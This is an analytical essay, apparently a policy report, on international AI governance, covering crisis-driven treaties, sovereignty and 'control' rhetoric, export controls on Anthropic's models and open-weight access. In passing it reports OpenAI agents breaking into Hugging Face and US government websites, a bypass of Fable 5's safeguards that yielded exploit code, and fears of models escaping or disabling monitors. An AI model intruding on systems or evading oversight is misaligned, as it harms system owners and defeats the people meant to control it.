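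WannaCry, malicious software that locked computers for ransom, is the weakest of the comparisons. In May 2017 it infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day. It disrupted British hospitals at a cost of £92 million, and investigators later attributed it to a group with links to North Korea. Britain reorganised how it handles cyber emergencies as a result. Wilkinson and colleagues concede that the attack produced "minimal" international governance because no institution had jurisdiction. They credit it with helping to clarify which targets are off limits, but note that governments had developed the relevant UN norms by 2015, two years before the attack.

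They also acknowledge failures. COVID-19 killed more than 7 million people by the official count, but governments still have no robust international system for handling similar threats, partly because they disputed its origin and blamed one another. An AI disaster could easily have the same result. If a model from an American company caused an epidemic in Asia, the harm would be uneven, and governments would dispute the cause and readily blame one another. They also cite climate change as a warning, since decades of visible damage have produced only inadequate commitments.

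All three of the report's full case studies begin with a crisis, so they cannot show that agreement is impossible without one. The report also contains a counterexample, the 2016 Kigali Amendment, in which governments agreed to phase down hydrofluorocarbons, a group of powerful greenhouse gases. American officials had led work on a draft years earlier, and it was ready when political support arrived. No single disaster forced the decision, though the amendment built on an existing treaty about the ozone layer.

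A binding agreement on frontier AI between the United States and China before any disaster would be the clearest evidence against the thesis. A disaster that met all four conditions and still changed nothing would also count against it, but inaction after a disaster that did not meet them all would be consistent with it. The G20 still endorsed light regulation weeks after OpenAI agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, but the break-in fell far short of harming every major power alike.

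The report's practical advice does not depend on how this turns out. Wilkinson and colleagues want governments to draft treaties in advance, agree on unacceptable risks, give AI safety institutes a formal role in emergencies and set up private channels between officials. Many of these measures could support Stauffacher's voluntary layer even if no crisis came.

### Agreements between rivals

Washington rejects global AI governance but still deals with Beijing on AI. In March 2026 Wilkinson and colleagues wrote that competition between the two had stalled discussions on global AI governance. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg 2026) reported that by September officials were discussing guardrails even as Trump rejected them in public. The two governments then agreed on a regular dialogue and a channel for incidents. On the day of his APEC speech against global rules,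 Trump also called for cooperation on "super intelligence", according to a Chinese foreign ministry account cited in *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (EconoTimes 2026).

The objection on principle is therefore strong against Stauffacher's plan to negotiate binding rules in a UN forum, but much weaker against a deal between two governments, which would need no permanent agency and could rotate its meetings between capitals. A bilateral deal would still have to define its terms. According to Stan, the White House did not specify what would count as an incident, so a dispute over whose companies would have to report, and what they would have to report, may still come.

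Rivals have also kept narrow agreements in other fields. Chinese and American banks remain on the same list of systemically important institutions, the duty to notify other countries of nuclear accidents outlasted the Cold War, and both the United States and China ratified the Kigali Amendment. The claim that no safety rule stays separate from sovereignty disputes for long is therefore too strong. Neither the banking nor the nuclear arrangement depends on a rival's inspectors seeing valuable secrets. Banks report to their own national supervisors, and a government can announce a reactor accident without handing over the reactor's design.

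That is encouraging for rules that only require states to report incidents, but nuclear accidents are easier for foreigners to detect than AI incidents. Swedish instruments picked up fallout from Chernobyl before Moscow announced the accident. If a developer lost control of a model inside its own data centre, there might be no trace abroad. Other governments would learn of it only if the developer's government told them or the model reached their own systems.

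## The case that sovereignty will carry safety rules

A government has selfish reasons to find out whether a developer in its territory has lost control of a model. Sovereignty means having the final say within a territory, and no state has that over a system that nobody can stop. Police can arrest a hacker and a court can fine a company, but neither threat works on software that has copied itself to servers its developer doesn't know about. Even a government that cared nothing for foreigners would therefore want developers to monitor their models, report failures quickly and be able to shut the models down. On this view, states that insisted on sovereignty would arrive at rules similar to those they would get by setting it aside at a few points, as Stauffacher asks.

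Governments already have some direct experience of the threat. In September 2026, OpenAI acknowledged that some of its agents had got into the websites of the US Commerce Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission, as Görgen (2026) recounts in *The AI "owners" are in and out of control*. In Britain, Prime Minister Andy Burnham said that AI tools had probably enabled a November attack on the Department for Work and Pensions. People who attack with AI are a different problem from AI that nobody controls, but both challenge a state's control over its own systems.

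### Britain's Manchester Compact

On 30 November 2026 Burnham told a committee of senior MPs that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety. Britain takes over from the United States, which had just pressed the same group not to create new AI regulators. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four elements:

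- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open with governments and the public about risks, and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check whether developers are managing the risks.
- AI is a force for good, built for science and medicine and kept away from bad actors.

Burnham went further in parts of the spoken version. According to the transcript in Byrne (2026), *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, he said the independent experts might be "embedded within the AI labs" and developers should concentrate models "in the hands of good actors". Concentrating models this way is hard to reconcile with open-weight models.

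The proposal combines a claim about safety with a claim about authority. Burnham said that AI's future "must be shaped by elected governments serving the public", and warned of recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI without human control. In a letter that Burnham read out in part, Britain's AI Security Institute said that how far this would go was highly uncertain. The institute believed, also with high uncertainty, that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee it. It also told the government that current safety methods have "significant limitations", according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

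The government has moved more slowly at home. Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for comprehensive AI legislation in September, and the government replied on 20 November by stressing the role of existing regulators. When asked about an AI bill ten days later, Burnham indicated that common international principles should come first (Business Quarter, *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation*, 2026). There is no timetable for a bill. Breese (2026) reported in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* that ministers had struggled to agree on how far rules should go and which risks they should cover.

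This order of work is awkward for the sovereignty argument. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published twelve days before Burnham spoke, lists gaps in British law, including statutory access to models, independent verification, mandatory incident reporting and a power to stop. The list overlaps heavily with the first three elements of the Compact, so Britain is asking the G20 to endorse principles that its own law does not yet secure. Britain has a reasonable defence, since most leading developers are American and a law it passed alone might only delay their products in Britain. But a government that saw uncontrolled AI as a threat to its own authority could be expected to give itself the power to stop it before seeking international agreement.

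Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill fits the argument better, because it would bring data centres under cyber security rules and require organisations to report serious attacks within 24 hours. But it would protect British systems from attack, not require developers to keep control of frontier models. So far, Britain provides better evidence that concern for state authority produces safety language than that it produces safety rules.

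### China's language of controllability

Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) notes that Burnham's plan needs both the United States and China. China already uses language similar to Burnham's. Its official formula is that AI must be "safe, reliable and controllable", which appears as "safe, secure and controllable" in the English text of President Xi's July speech in Shanghai (*Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*, 2026). Xi called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to ensure that AI is "always under human control". Four months later, Burnham's central principle was that humans "must always retain control over AI systems".

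The Communist Party's theory journal, Qiushi, was more specific in November. It published *How to Address the Practical Challenges of Global AI Governance* (2026), an essay signed Qing Yuan, which warns that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. The essay also warns that during an intelligence explosion, AI might develop goals that differ from what humans expect, and might even threaten human survival. It adds that no single country can manage such risks alone. On 27 November Qiushi's website republished the passage in a shorter article about the challenges of governance. The essay has no legal force, but Qiushi is much closer to the leadership than the study for the World Internet Conference, which carried a disclaimer that it did not represent any country's position.

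Qing Yuan also defends sovereignty, arguing that countries should respect each state's right to choose governance that suits its conditions and should not impose a single regulatory template. Qing Yuan would still set safety red lines that nobody may cross, which resembles Stauffacher's combination of a common core and national discretion. Qing Yuan proposes a different order, though, starting with less sensitive subjects such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief, because rival blocs are unlikely to reach a full consensus soon. Loss of control, the most alarming risk in the essay, would presumably have to wait.

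Chinese writers also use the risk to criticise the United States. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, Zhong Yan (2026) wrote in *Who Takes the Blame if AI Gets Out of Control?*, a commentary on Qiushi's website, that loss of control is increasingly accepted as a real danger. Zhong blamed America's market-led approach for too little attention to safety, and criticised the EU for holding back innovation. Such criticism serves national rivalry, but it could still have some use, because a government that condemns a rival's laxity gives others a standard to apply when one of its own companies has an accident.

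"Controllable" has also served commercial ends unrelated to worries about machines escaping human oversight. In 2014 China's banking regulator told banks to adopt "secure and controllable" technology. Foreign suppliers feared that the rule would shut them out, and the regulator suspended it the next year after they objected.

### Safety as resilience

Interest in the idea extends beyond the large powers. The Digital Cooperation Organization (DCO) is a Riyadh-based intergovernmental body whose members include Saudi Arabia, Nigeria and Pakistan. In August 2026 it published a report by Belli and Bhinder, *Cooperative Digital Sovereignty and Artificial Intelligence*, which recommends that members treat AI safety, cybersecurity and "cognitive resilience" as "strategic sovereignty issues".

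Belli and Bhinder argue that as AI enters power grids, banks and government offices, its failures become failures of the state. A country that relies on foreign companies for cloud protection or incident response may be unable to deal with these failures itself. They therefore want states to share threat intelligence, coordinate risk assessments and prepare joint responses, while each keeps control of its own operations. They argue that sovereignty and cooperation reinforce each other.

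That is probably the clearest statement of the view that sovereignty can carry safety rules, though the report includes a disclaimer that it does not necessarily represent the DCO or its members. The recommendation also changes what "safety" means. It is mostly about keeping deployed systems reliable and secure, and it mentions neither loss of control nor weapons of mass destruction. Joint incident response would help in a catastrophe, but a state could follow all of this advice without asking whether a frontier developer can shut down its own model.

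### From safety to security

Britain and the United States both dropped "safety" from the names of their AI institutes in 2025. In February, days after the Paris summit, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Ministers said it would concentrate on weapons, cyberattacks and serious crime, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. In June the US Commerce Department turned its own AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick complained that censorship and regulation had long been justified in the name of national security. The centre's new duties included looking for security flaws in adversaries' AI systems and resisting burdensome foreign regulation of American technology.

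The international network of such institutes, which began in 2024 with "AI Safety Institutes" in its name, has also changed its name. A ministerial answer in UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) calls it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain chairs it, and the United States is still a member.

Both institutes kept working on catastrophic risk after dropping "safety" from their names, testing models for dangerous biological and cyber abilities. Britain's narrower remit arguably brought its institute closer to the catastrophic-risk framing. Loss of control fits less easily under "security", which usually implies an enemy. In the same ministerial answer, given in September, the government responded to a question about the dangers of superintelligent AI by citing existing regulators and "national security matters", but did not mention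 human control. Two months later, on the advice of Britain's institute, Burnham made human control the centre of his proposal.

Chinese readers could easily miss the distinction, because the Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security. A translator can render the British institute's old and new names identically. A Chinese official who promises *anquan* may mean an obedient model, a network that resists hackers, or a stable political order.

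### Two meanings of control

"Control" is ambiguous in a similar way. It can mean that people are able to oversee and stop a model, or that a state decides what the model may say. The main texts differ more on the second meaning than on the first:

| Text | Oversight of AI systems | Speech and information |
|---|---|---|
| Prime Minister's Office | Humans "must always retain control" | No demand about content |
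| Xi | AI is "always under human control" | AI should not erode "the uniqueness of cultures of different countries" |
| Qing Yuan | AI must remain under human control | Forged audio of politicians and altered historical images are security risks |
| Belli and Bhinder | States should coordinate on AI safety | States should counter manipulation, within human rights law |

Developers can use much the same methods for safety and for political control. Training that makes a model refuse to help with a pathogen can also make it refuse to discuss the Tiananmen Square killings of 1989. China's 2023 rules for generative AI services require content to uphold "core socialist values", so a developer there has to satisfy both demands. But meeting one demand does not ensure that a model meets the other. For example, a model could avoid every forbidden topic and still disable the software that monitors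 it.

Critics can reasonably fear that an international promise to keep AI "under control" would make censorship look respectable. Even the threat of forged audio, which any government might want to stop, can become a pretext for suppressing genuine recordings. Belli and Bhinder say that measures for cognitive resilience must respect freedom of expression, access to information and due process. This condition would help where courts enforce those rights, but elsewhere a government could accept it formally and still censor.

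A better reply is to define control by what a system does when people try to oversee it. An agreement could set tests for whether a model stops on command, hides its actions from monitors or copies itself without permission. None of these tests involves the model's political opinions. Governments that censor their citizens already do so without an AI treaty, so an agreement limited to such tests would give them little new power. The wording would need care, though, because Burnham's first element, that AI "does what we want", does not specify whether "we" means users, developers or governments. If incident reports could cover content, a government might report a foreign chatbot's account of the country's history as a safety failure. Qing Yuan lists altered historical images in the same paragraph as attacks on water and power systems, which suggests the worry is realistic.

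### Control and the race

A state that guards its own control may still race to build stronger systems. *From Technological Change to Global Governance* (Zhou Li, 2026) describes an escalating contest in which Chinese companies are narrowing the American lead while publishing their models' weights. One of its examples is GLM-5.3, which beat Anthropic's Mythos 5 on a test of reasoning about software vulnerabilities. Xi's speech encourages open source and, in the next paragraph, demands that AI stay under human control. But neither the developer nor Beijing can switch off copies of an open-weight model running abroad. If control always came first, China would presumably restrict such releases. Its tolerance of them suggests that it highly values the markets and influence they bring.

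The United States is a harder case for the theory, because a direct intrusion on the state did not lead it to claim more authority over AI companies. On 29 September, days after OpenAI confirmed that its agents had reached government websites, President Trump and the heads of large AI companies signed a "morally binding" commitment at the White House. According to Görgen, the commitment leaves audits to the companies' own boards and gives no public authority the power to receive reports or impose penalties.

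Defenders of the theory can answer that states often race to develop a weapon while keeping it under tight control. From the 1960s the United States fitted locks to many of its nuclear weapons to prevent unauthorised use, and the Soviet leadership also kept a tight hold on its warheads. Both did so without needing a treaty, and both continued the arms race. Similar self-interest could give every country with a leading AI developer a reason to require shutdown mechanisms, monitoring and protection against theft. Those rules would make accidents less likely even if they did not slow development or allow foreign inspections.

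The nuclear comparison understates one risk. A lock on a warhead works just as well when the warhead is more powerful, but the AI Security Institute warns that AI may become too capable for the methods used to control it. If so, a state that kept racing could lose the control it was trying to protect, even with every rule in place.

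## The case for putting access first

Most governments have no frontier AI developer in their territory to control. They rely on foreign companies' models, and their most immediate worry is that a company or its government will cut them off. Many conclude that shared limits on AI should wait until their own access is secure.

This view responds to large imbalances in computing power and in who takes part in governing AI. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports a UN scientific panel's finding that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, China has about 15%, and all other countries share the remaining 10% or so. Stauffacher reports that 118 countries, most of them in the Global South, belong to none of the major international initiatives on AI governance.

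### Why limits look premature

Part of the objection is about who writes the rules. Countries with advanced AI industries have designed most of the existing frameworks, while the countries most exposed to AI's effects have had the least say, according to ITU's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026). Stauffacher warns that a treaty on extreme risks could look like those who already have the technology "pulling up the ladder behind them".

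Governments also have more pressing problems. Stanford's Program on Geopolitics, Technology, and Governance found that AI-aided epidemics and rogue agents are seen as remote in sovereignty debates in many middle powers and emerging economies. The dangers people there recognise are the loss of informal jobs and lower pay for their part in global supply chains. Some poorer countries depend on call-centre, transcription and junior software work, which is among the first work AI automates.

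There is also a tactical reason to wait. A country without chips or models has little to trade except its consent. If it signs a safety treaty first and asks for computing power later, the powerful states will already have what they wanted.

The claim that catastrophes are a rich country's concern is the weakest part of the case. An engineered epidemic would probably do the most harm in the countries with the weakest hospitals, whether or not they had any AI. But poorer countries have reason to distrust promises of sharing, since rich countries bought up most of the early COVID-19 vaccine supply.

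### What the UN consultations found

Before the UN's Global Dialogue met in July 2026, its organisers collected more than 1,500 written submissions. The ITU reports that governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, and that most other groups put safety first. Capacity-building means help with things like computing power, data, skills and institutions.

This ranking shows what governments want most, but it isn't evidence that they oppose rules on catastrophic risk or that the other groups support them. The questionnaire, as it appears in Global Digital Justice Forum's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), listed seven themes and let respondents choose up to four, so a government could pick both capacity and safety. The safety option, "safe, secure and trustworthy AI", covers an unreliable medical chatbot as well as loss of control.

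The split also does not run neatly between rich and poor countries. *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Aneja and Gupta, 2026) reports that more than half of the submissions came from Asia and Africa, and that civil society sent more than any other group. The preference for safety outside government is therefore unlikely to be purely Western, though we cannot tell from these totals how Asian or African civil society groups ranked the themes. One possible explanation for the split is that governments can expect to receive any money for capacity-building themselves.

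According to UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, the dialogue's co-chairs, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, recorded some agreement that countries must build "capacity, not access alone". Capacity includes the ability to develop and govern AI, so this is a larger demand than a subscription to a foreign model.

### Present harms

Some critics dispute the governments' priorities too. Aneja and Gupta, of the research group Digital Futures Lab, object to the assumption that more AI is good for development and that a lack of it is a deficit to overcome, and they ask who profits from the spread of AI. They also complain that the dialogue paid little attention to the companies and governments responsible for already documented harms, and largely left out warfare and domestic surveillance. GSA (2026), another civil society submission, asks for moratoria on AI systems that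 pose unacceptable risks and bases the request on UN human rights guidance.

In 2023, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and colleagues made a sharper version of this criticism against the catastrophic-risk framing. They were responding to an open letter that called for a pause in training the largest models, and they argued that talk of hypothetical future AI distracts from what companies are already doing with existing systems.

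There is some evidence of such a distraction. When British ministers narrowed the remit of their AI institute in 2025, they dropped bias, among other subjects. But the critics and the people worried about catastrophe often want the same measures. Aneja and Gupta call for mandatory disclosures by frontier companies, incident reporting and enforceable red lines, all of which would also help prevent a disaster. The two camps disagree mainly about which harms should trigger these measures, and a narrow core limited to catastrophic risks would leave out most of the harms the critics have documented.

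### The nuclear bargain

Stauffacher proposes meeting the demand for access by negotiating it together with the safety rules, as governments did for nuclear technology. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, recognises five nuclear-weapon states and requires all other members to renounce nuclear weapons. In return, Article IV confirms every member's right to peaceful nuclear energy and commits members to the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and knowledge. In Article VI, the five also promised to negotiate towards disarmament.

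Many states in the Global South think the nuclear powers and their allies did not keep their side of the bargain. Article IV names no amounts, dates or suppliers, so a breach is hard to prove. In 1974 India exploded a device made with plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. The main exporting countries then formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group and restricted sales of sensitive technology, especially for enriching uranium and reprocessing spent fuel. Many treaty members without that technology thought the suppliers had privately taken back part of a public promise. In 2008 the same group exempted India from its main trade restriction, which gave much of the bargain's benefit to a country that had refused to join the treaty.

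The suppliers can fairly reply that they restricted the steps that lead most directly to a bomb, and that many countries lacked the money or the electricity grid for a reactor anyway. But the treaty left the suppliers to decide where peaceful use ended, and an AI treaty could easily do the same.

Stauffacher therefore wants access that is "real, funded, and early", in three forms:

- help with adapting open models to national languages, laws, farming and health care, which he thinks would deliver most of the development value at a fraction of the cost of training a new model;
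- regional computing centres that several countries pay for together, as European states did for the physics laboratory CERN;
- public money for open models such as Apertus, for which two Swiss universities published the weights, the training data and the method.

The nuclear model fits AI badly in one respect. Power stations and bombs are separate things that share some technology, whereas the same frontier model can be both useful and dangerous. A model that finds flaws in a bank's software so that the bank can fix them can also find those flaws for a thief. A supplier that keeps such a model on its own servers can monitor how customers use it, but can also cut them off. If it hands over the weights, it can do neither. The control that helps a supplier prevent misuse therefore also makes its customers' access less dependable.

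Stanford's Program on Geopolitics, Technology, and Governance considers a smaller bargain, in which the United States would guarantee access to frontier models in exchange for safety and security commitments. The program expects this to work best with countries that have something Washington wants, such as India's data or Brazil's energy. Even these countries might be able to threaten to withhold such resources only once, because suppliers would then look elsewhere. The program also doubts that other governments would trust an American guarantee, and the events of that June had given them a reason for distrust.

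### Anthropic's models in June 2026

On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer, and only a small group of partners could use it for defensive security work. Researchers at Amazon then found a way around Fable 5's safeguards that got it to identify software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit a flaw.

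Commerce Secretary Lutnick's order of 12 June required Anthropic to obtain a licence before it gave any foreign person access to either model. The order covered citizens of allied countries, foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so Americans lost access too. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives most of the sequence:

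| Date | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | The general public | A small group of partners |
| 12 June | Nobody outside Anthropic | Nobody outside Anthropic |
| 26 June | Nobody outside Anthropic | Approved US organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure |
| 1 July | The general public, worldwide | Approved US organisations, with talks continuing about other American and foreign partners |

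Lutnick's stated reason was the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). He cited two legal powers, described in Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A separate regulation lets the Commerce Department require a licence if an item poses an unacceptable risk of reaching military intelligence users in listed countries.

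Both were a stretch. The department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely does not count as an export, and Congress was still considering a bill to extend controls to remote access. A Harvard Law Review blog essay points out that the regulation on military intelligence covers particular countries, yet Lutnick applied it to foreigners from every country. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

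The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June. Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases. It also agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity to the government, and work with it on protocols for these and future models, according to Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls.

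For governments that put access first, the order in which users regained access matters as much as the shutdown. The first exceptions officials made for Mythos 5 were for American organisations. At the G7 summit in France that month, Lutnick had offered "trusted partners" privileged access to the latest models, according to CEPA's *US AI Export Controls Cause Furor*. But partners that lose access on the same evening as rivals have reason to doubt the value of that privilege.

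Satellite navigation shows how allies respond to such doubts. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000 and afterwards kept the ability to deny it in a crisis. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) recall in *Sovereign by necessity?* that this possibility was enough for Europe to build its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance. Few countries could respond to the events of June by building their own leading AI model, because the cost of training one has been growing two to three and a half times each year.

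### Security or advantage?

Commercial advantage is a poor explanation for the June order, which took an American company's best products off the market as the company prepared to go public. The order also undercut the administration's own programme to export American AI. Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser, told Axios that the willingness to cut off all foreign users showed that the programme's strategy was "no longer relevant" to decision-makers.

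Security explains the order better, but not completely. Mythos 5 was exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and the government had learned of a way past the safeguards on the model's public version. But Anthropic found in tests that weaker models could identify the same flaws. One of these was Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, which American export controls could not restrict. The order's breadth is also hard to justify on security grounds, since guarding against Chinese and Russian intelligence does not require cutting off a hospital in Denmark. Haste may explain some of this. S&P Global (2026) reported that the head of the department's export control bureau told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the order.

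A third possibility is that officials were punishing Anthropic. Earlier in the year the company had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had designated it a supply chain risk. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes speculation that the government had singled the company out. Accounts differ on what happened in the days before the order. An official told Axios that the administration had asked Anthropic to pause the release and failed, while a person close to the company told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 and approved it. But officials were not concerned only about Anthropic, since OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners that month at the government's request. It seems most likely that officials had a real worry about security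 and that distrust of the company made it worse.

Chip controls have a longer record. In October 2022 the United States restricted sales to China of advanced chips and the equipment to make them, and it later extended the restrictions to countries from which chips might be diverted. The Biden administration's framework of January 2025 went much further. As Woodward and Rogoyski describe it, the framework gave eighteen close allies preferential access, gave countries under arms embargoes almost none, and capped the computing power that all other countries could import. Switzerland, the home of Apertus, was among the capped countries. The Trump administration rescinded the framework in May 2025, before its main obligations took effect.

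The administration then eased controls on China itself. Senator Jeanne Shaheen (2025) complained to Lutnick that it had done so "seemingly without securing anything in return". In January 2026, members of Congress (2026) protested against Trump's decision to approve sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China.

American chipmakers lost a large market under the original controls, so security explains the controls better than profit does. The later sales are easier to explain commercially. But the two motives are hard to separate, because many American politicians regard a technological lead as a form of security. The members of Congress who objected to the H200 sales described the purpose of the controls as "military and technological superiority". Francesca Bria (2026), in *Digital sovereignty and a new multilateralism for the AI era*, calls the approach since May 2025 "managed scarcity", in which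 waivers and bilateral deals have replaced general rules. For a country that wants chips, this change matters more than the motive, because it could read in a published rule what it was allowed to buy, whereas a waiver depends on staying in Washington's favour.

### Open weights as a route to sovereignty

Open weights appeal to governments that put access first because they let a country use a model without depending on the supplier's goodwill. A health ministry can download a model, adapt it to a local language and keep patients' records in the country, and no foreign official can take the copy back. Chinese companies and Swiss universities both publish open-weight models, so a country does not have to choose one bloc.

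For many uses these models are good enough. The gap is wider in security work, where a defender may need the best tools available. In July 2026 the British and American AI institutes tested Kimi K3, a new open-weight model from Moonshot AI, against leading closed models with their safeguards switched off. Woodward and Rogoyski report the results:

| Test | Kimi K3 | Leading closed models |
|---|---|---|
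| Taking full control through flaws in a browser component, 41 tasks | 0 | About 20 |
| Average progress through a simulated 32-step network attack | Step 17 | Step 28.5 |
| Complete attacks on the simulated network, 10 attempts | 1 | 6 or 7 |

Open models have improved since then. Epoch AI estimates that by October the best of them was about six or seven months behind the best closed models on cyber tasks. A country that relied on open weights would have capable tools, but an attacker with access to a newer closed model would have better ones.

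Open weights also shift dependence from the model to the resources needed to run it. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, or weights. Storing them takes about 1.4 terabytes even at four bits each, far more than the memory of any single AI chip, and serving many users takes much more hardware. A country that uses this Chinese model instead of an American one could still need American chips to run it. It would also need reliable electricity and engineers, and Stauffacher warns that donated hardware achieves nothing without them.

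The supply of new models is not guaranteed either. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that Beijing could restrict future releases, for example after someone used a Chinese model to attack Chinese interests. Existing copies would still work but would fall further behind each month. Apertus gives more lasting independence than most open-weight models because other countries can study its data and training method and learn to build their own.

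Open weights therefore meet much of the demand for access but less of the demand for capacity. They protect a state from having its current tools withdrawn, but do not give it the means to build new ones.

### What open weights do to safety rules

Stauffacher counts open models as the access half of his bargain, but they weaken the safety half. When a developer keeps a model on its own servers, it can watch for misuse, repair a safeguard or shut the model down, as Anthropic did in June. Once the developer publishes the weights, users can remove the safeguards and run the model without anyone watching. In the July tests, Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive operations.

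States could still require developers to test a model for dangerous abilities before publication and withhold the weights if it failed. This would work only if every country with a capable developer took part, because one release from outside the agreement would give everyone those abilities. Countries that rely on free models would also have a strong reason to oppose such a rule, because a ban on publishing weights would take away their most secure form of access.

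If the gap that Epoch AI measured holds, rules that bind only a few closed developers would delay a dangerous cyber ability by about half a year. That delay is still useful. Anthropic restricted Mythos 5 to defensive work so that its partners could find and repair flaws before attackers had similar tools. A delay helps much less against biological misuse, since nobody can fix people's vulnerability to disease in six months the way they can fix software.

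Developers could agree to hold back the weights of the most capable models for a fixed period while security teams in every participating country had supervised access. The weights would then become public unless tests had found a danger that defenders could not fix. This would give poorer countries a reason to accept the wait, but it would depend on the frontier states letting foreign teams in at the start, and in June 2026 the US government reopened Mythos 5 to American organisations first.

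## Coalitions in the internet sovereignty disputes

For two decades before Washington cut off Anthropic's foreign customers, governments had complained about depending on American technology. Those complaints were about the internet, and they left a long record of votes and signatures. One camp, led by the United States, wanted companies, engineers and the bodies they had built to keep running the internet, while another, led by Russia and China, wanted governments to decide how it was run. The leaders rarely changed their positions, but many other states switched sides depending on the question.

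### The Tunis compromise

The UN held its World Summit on the Information Society (WSIS) in two parts, in Geneva in 2003 and in Tunis in 2005. The main dispute was over ICANN, which worked under a contract with the US Commerce Department, which had final approval over changes to the root of the domain name system. China, Brazil, Iran and many other developing countries thought no single government should have that power, and wanted an intergovernmental arrangement instead. The EU had mostly sided with Washington, but in September 2005 it proposed that governments jointly set the principles behind internet names and numbers. US Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice wrote to the British foreign secretary, whose country then held the EU presidency, to ask the Europeans to reconsider.

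Negotiators settled the internet chapter just before the Tunis meeting opened. The official WSIS report records that a subcommittee under Pakistan's ambassador, Masood Khan, met seven times in three days. The result, WSIS's *Tunis Agenda for the Information Society* (2005), gave each side sentences to quote:

- Paragraph 35 calls policy authority over internet-related public policy issues "the sovereign right of States".
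- Paragraph 55 recognises that existing arrangements "have worked effectively", with the private sector leading day-to-day operations.
- Paragraph 63 tells countries to stay out of decisions about one another's national domain endings, such as .br for Brazil.
- Paragraphs 68 and 69 give all governments an equal role in international internet policy, through "enhanced cooperation", but keep them out of routine technical matters.

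The critics got the Internet Governance Forum instead of an oversight body. The forum could discuss any public policy issue about the internet and make recommendations "where appropriate", but it had no oversight role, no binding powers and no part in technical operations. Paragraph 73 describes it as both "multilateral" and "multi-stakeholder", so each camp kept its preferred term.

The United States therefore kept its authority over the root, and the critics received a promise of "enhanced cooperation" that nobody had defined. The two sides had mostly agreed to continue the dispute, and this arrangement lasted seven years.

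### The Dubai conference

In December 2012 the ITU brought 151 states to Dubai to revise the International Telecommunication Regulations, a 1988 treaty. Many came to discuss money. Pepper and Sharp, of the network equipment maker Cisco, explain that under the old rules the country where a phone call began paid the country where it ended. Rich countries made more of the calls, and the rates were often well above cost, so the system subsidized poorer countries. The United States left the system in 1997, others followed, and internet calling reduced the payments further.

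At the end of the first week of the treaty negotiations, Russia, China, Algeria, Sudan, Saudi Arabia, Bahrain, the United Arab Emirates and Iraq announced a draft that would have given governments the right to manage internet names, numbers and addresses. The United States, Britain and their allies kept these provisions out of the treaty, which does not contain the word "internet". In return, Russia got Resolution 3, a separate, non-binding text.

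Resolution 3 invites governments to discuss internet policy at the ITU and instructs the ITU's secretary-general to play "an active and constructive role". The dispute was largely about which parts of the Tunis compromise the resolution repeated. It cites paragraph 35, on sovereign rights, and borrows the passage on governments' equal role. Several countries tried and failed to add paragraph 55, on the success of existing arrangements. Sweden objected that the resolution quoted only parts of the Tunis Agenda, in a formal declaration printed in ITU's *Final Acts of the World Conference on International Telecommunications* (2013).

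The way the resolution passed caused as much anger. The ITU normally decides by consensus, and its secretary-general had promised that the Dubai conference would too. At about 1:30 a.m. on 13 December, the conference chair, Mohamed Al Ghanim of the United Arab Emirates, asked for a "sense of the room". Delegates raised their name plates, and he declared that the majority had adopted the resolution. *WCIT Split After Split "Vote" On Internet Governance Resolution* (Ermert, 2012) reports that New Zealand, Sweden and Spain recorded reservations.

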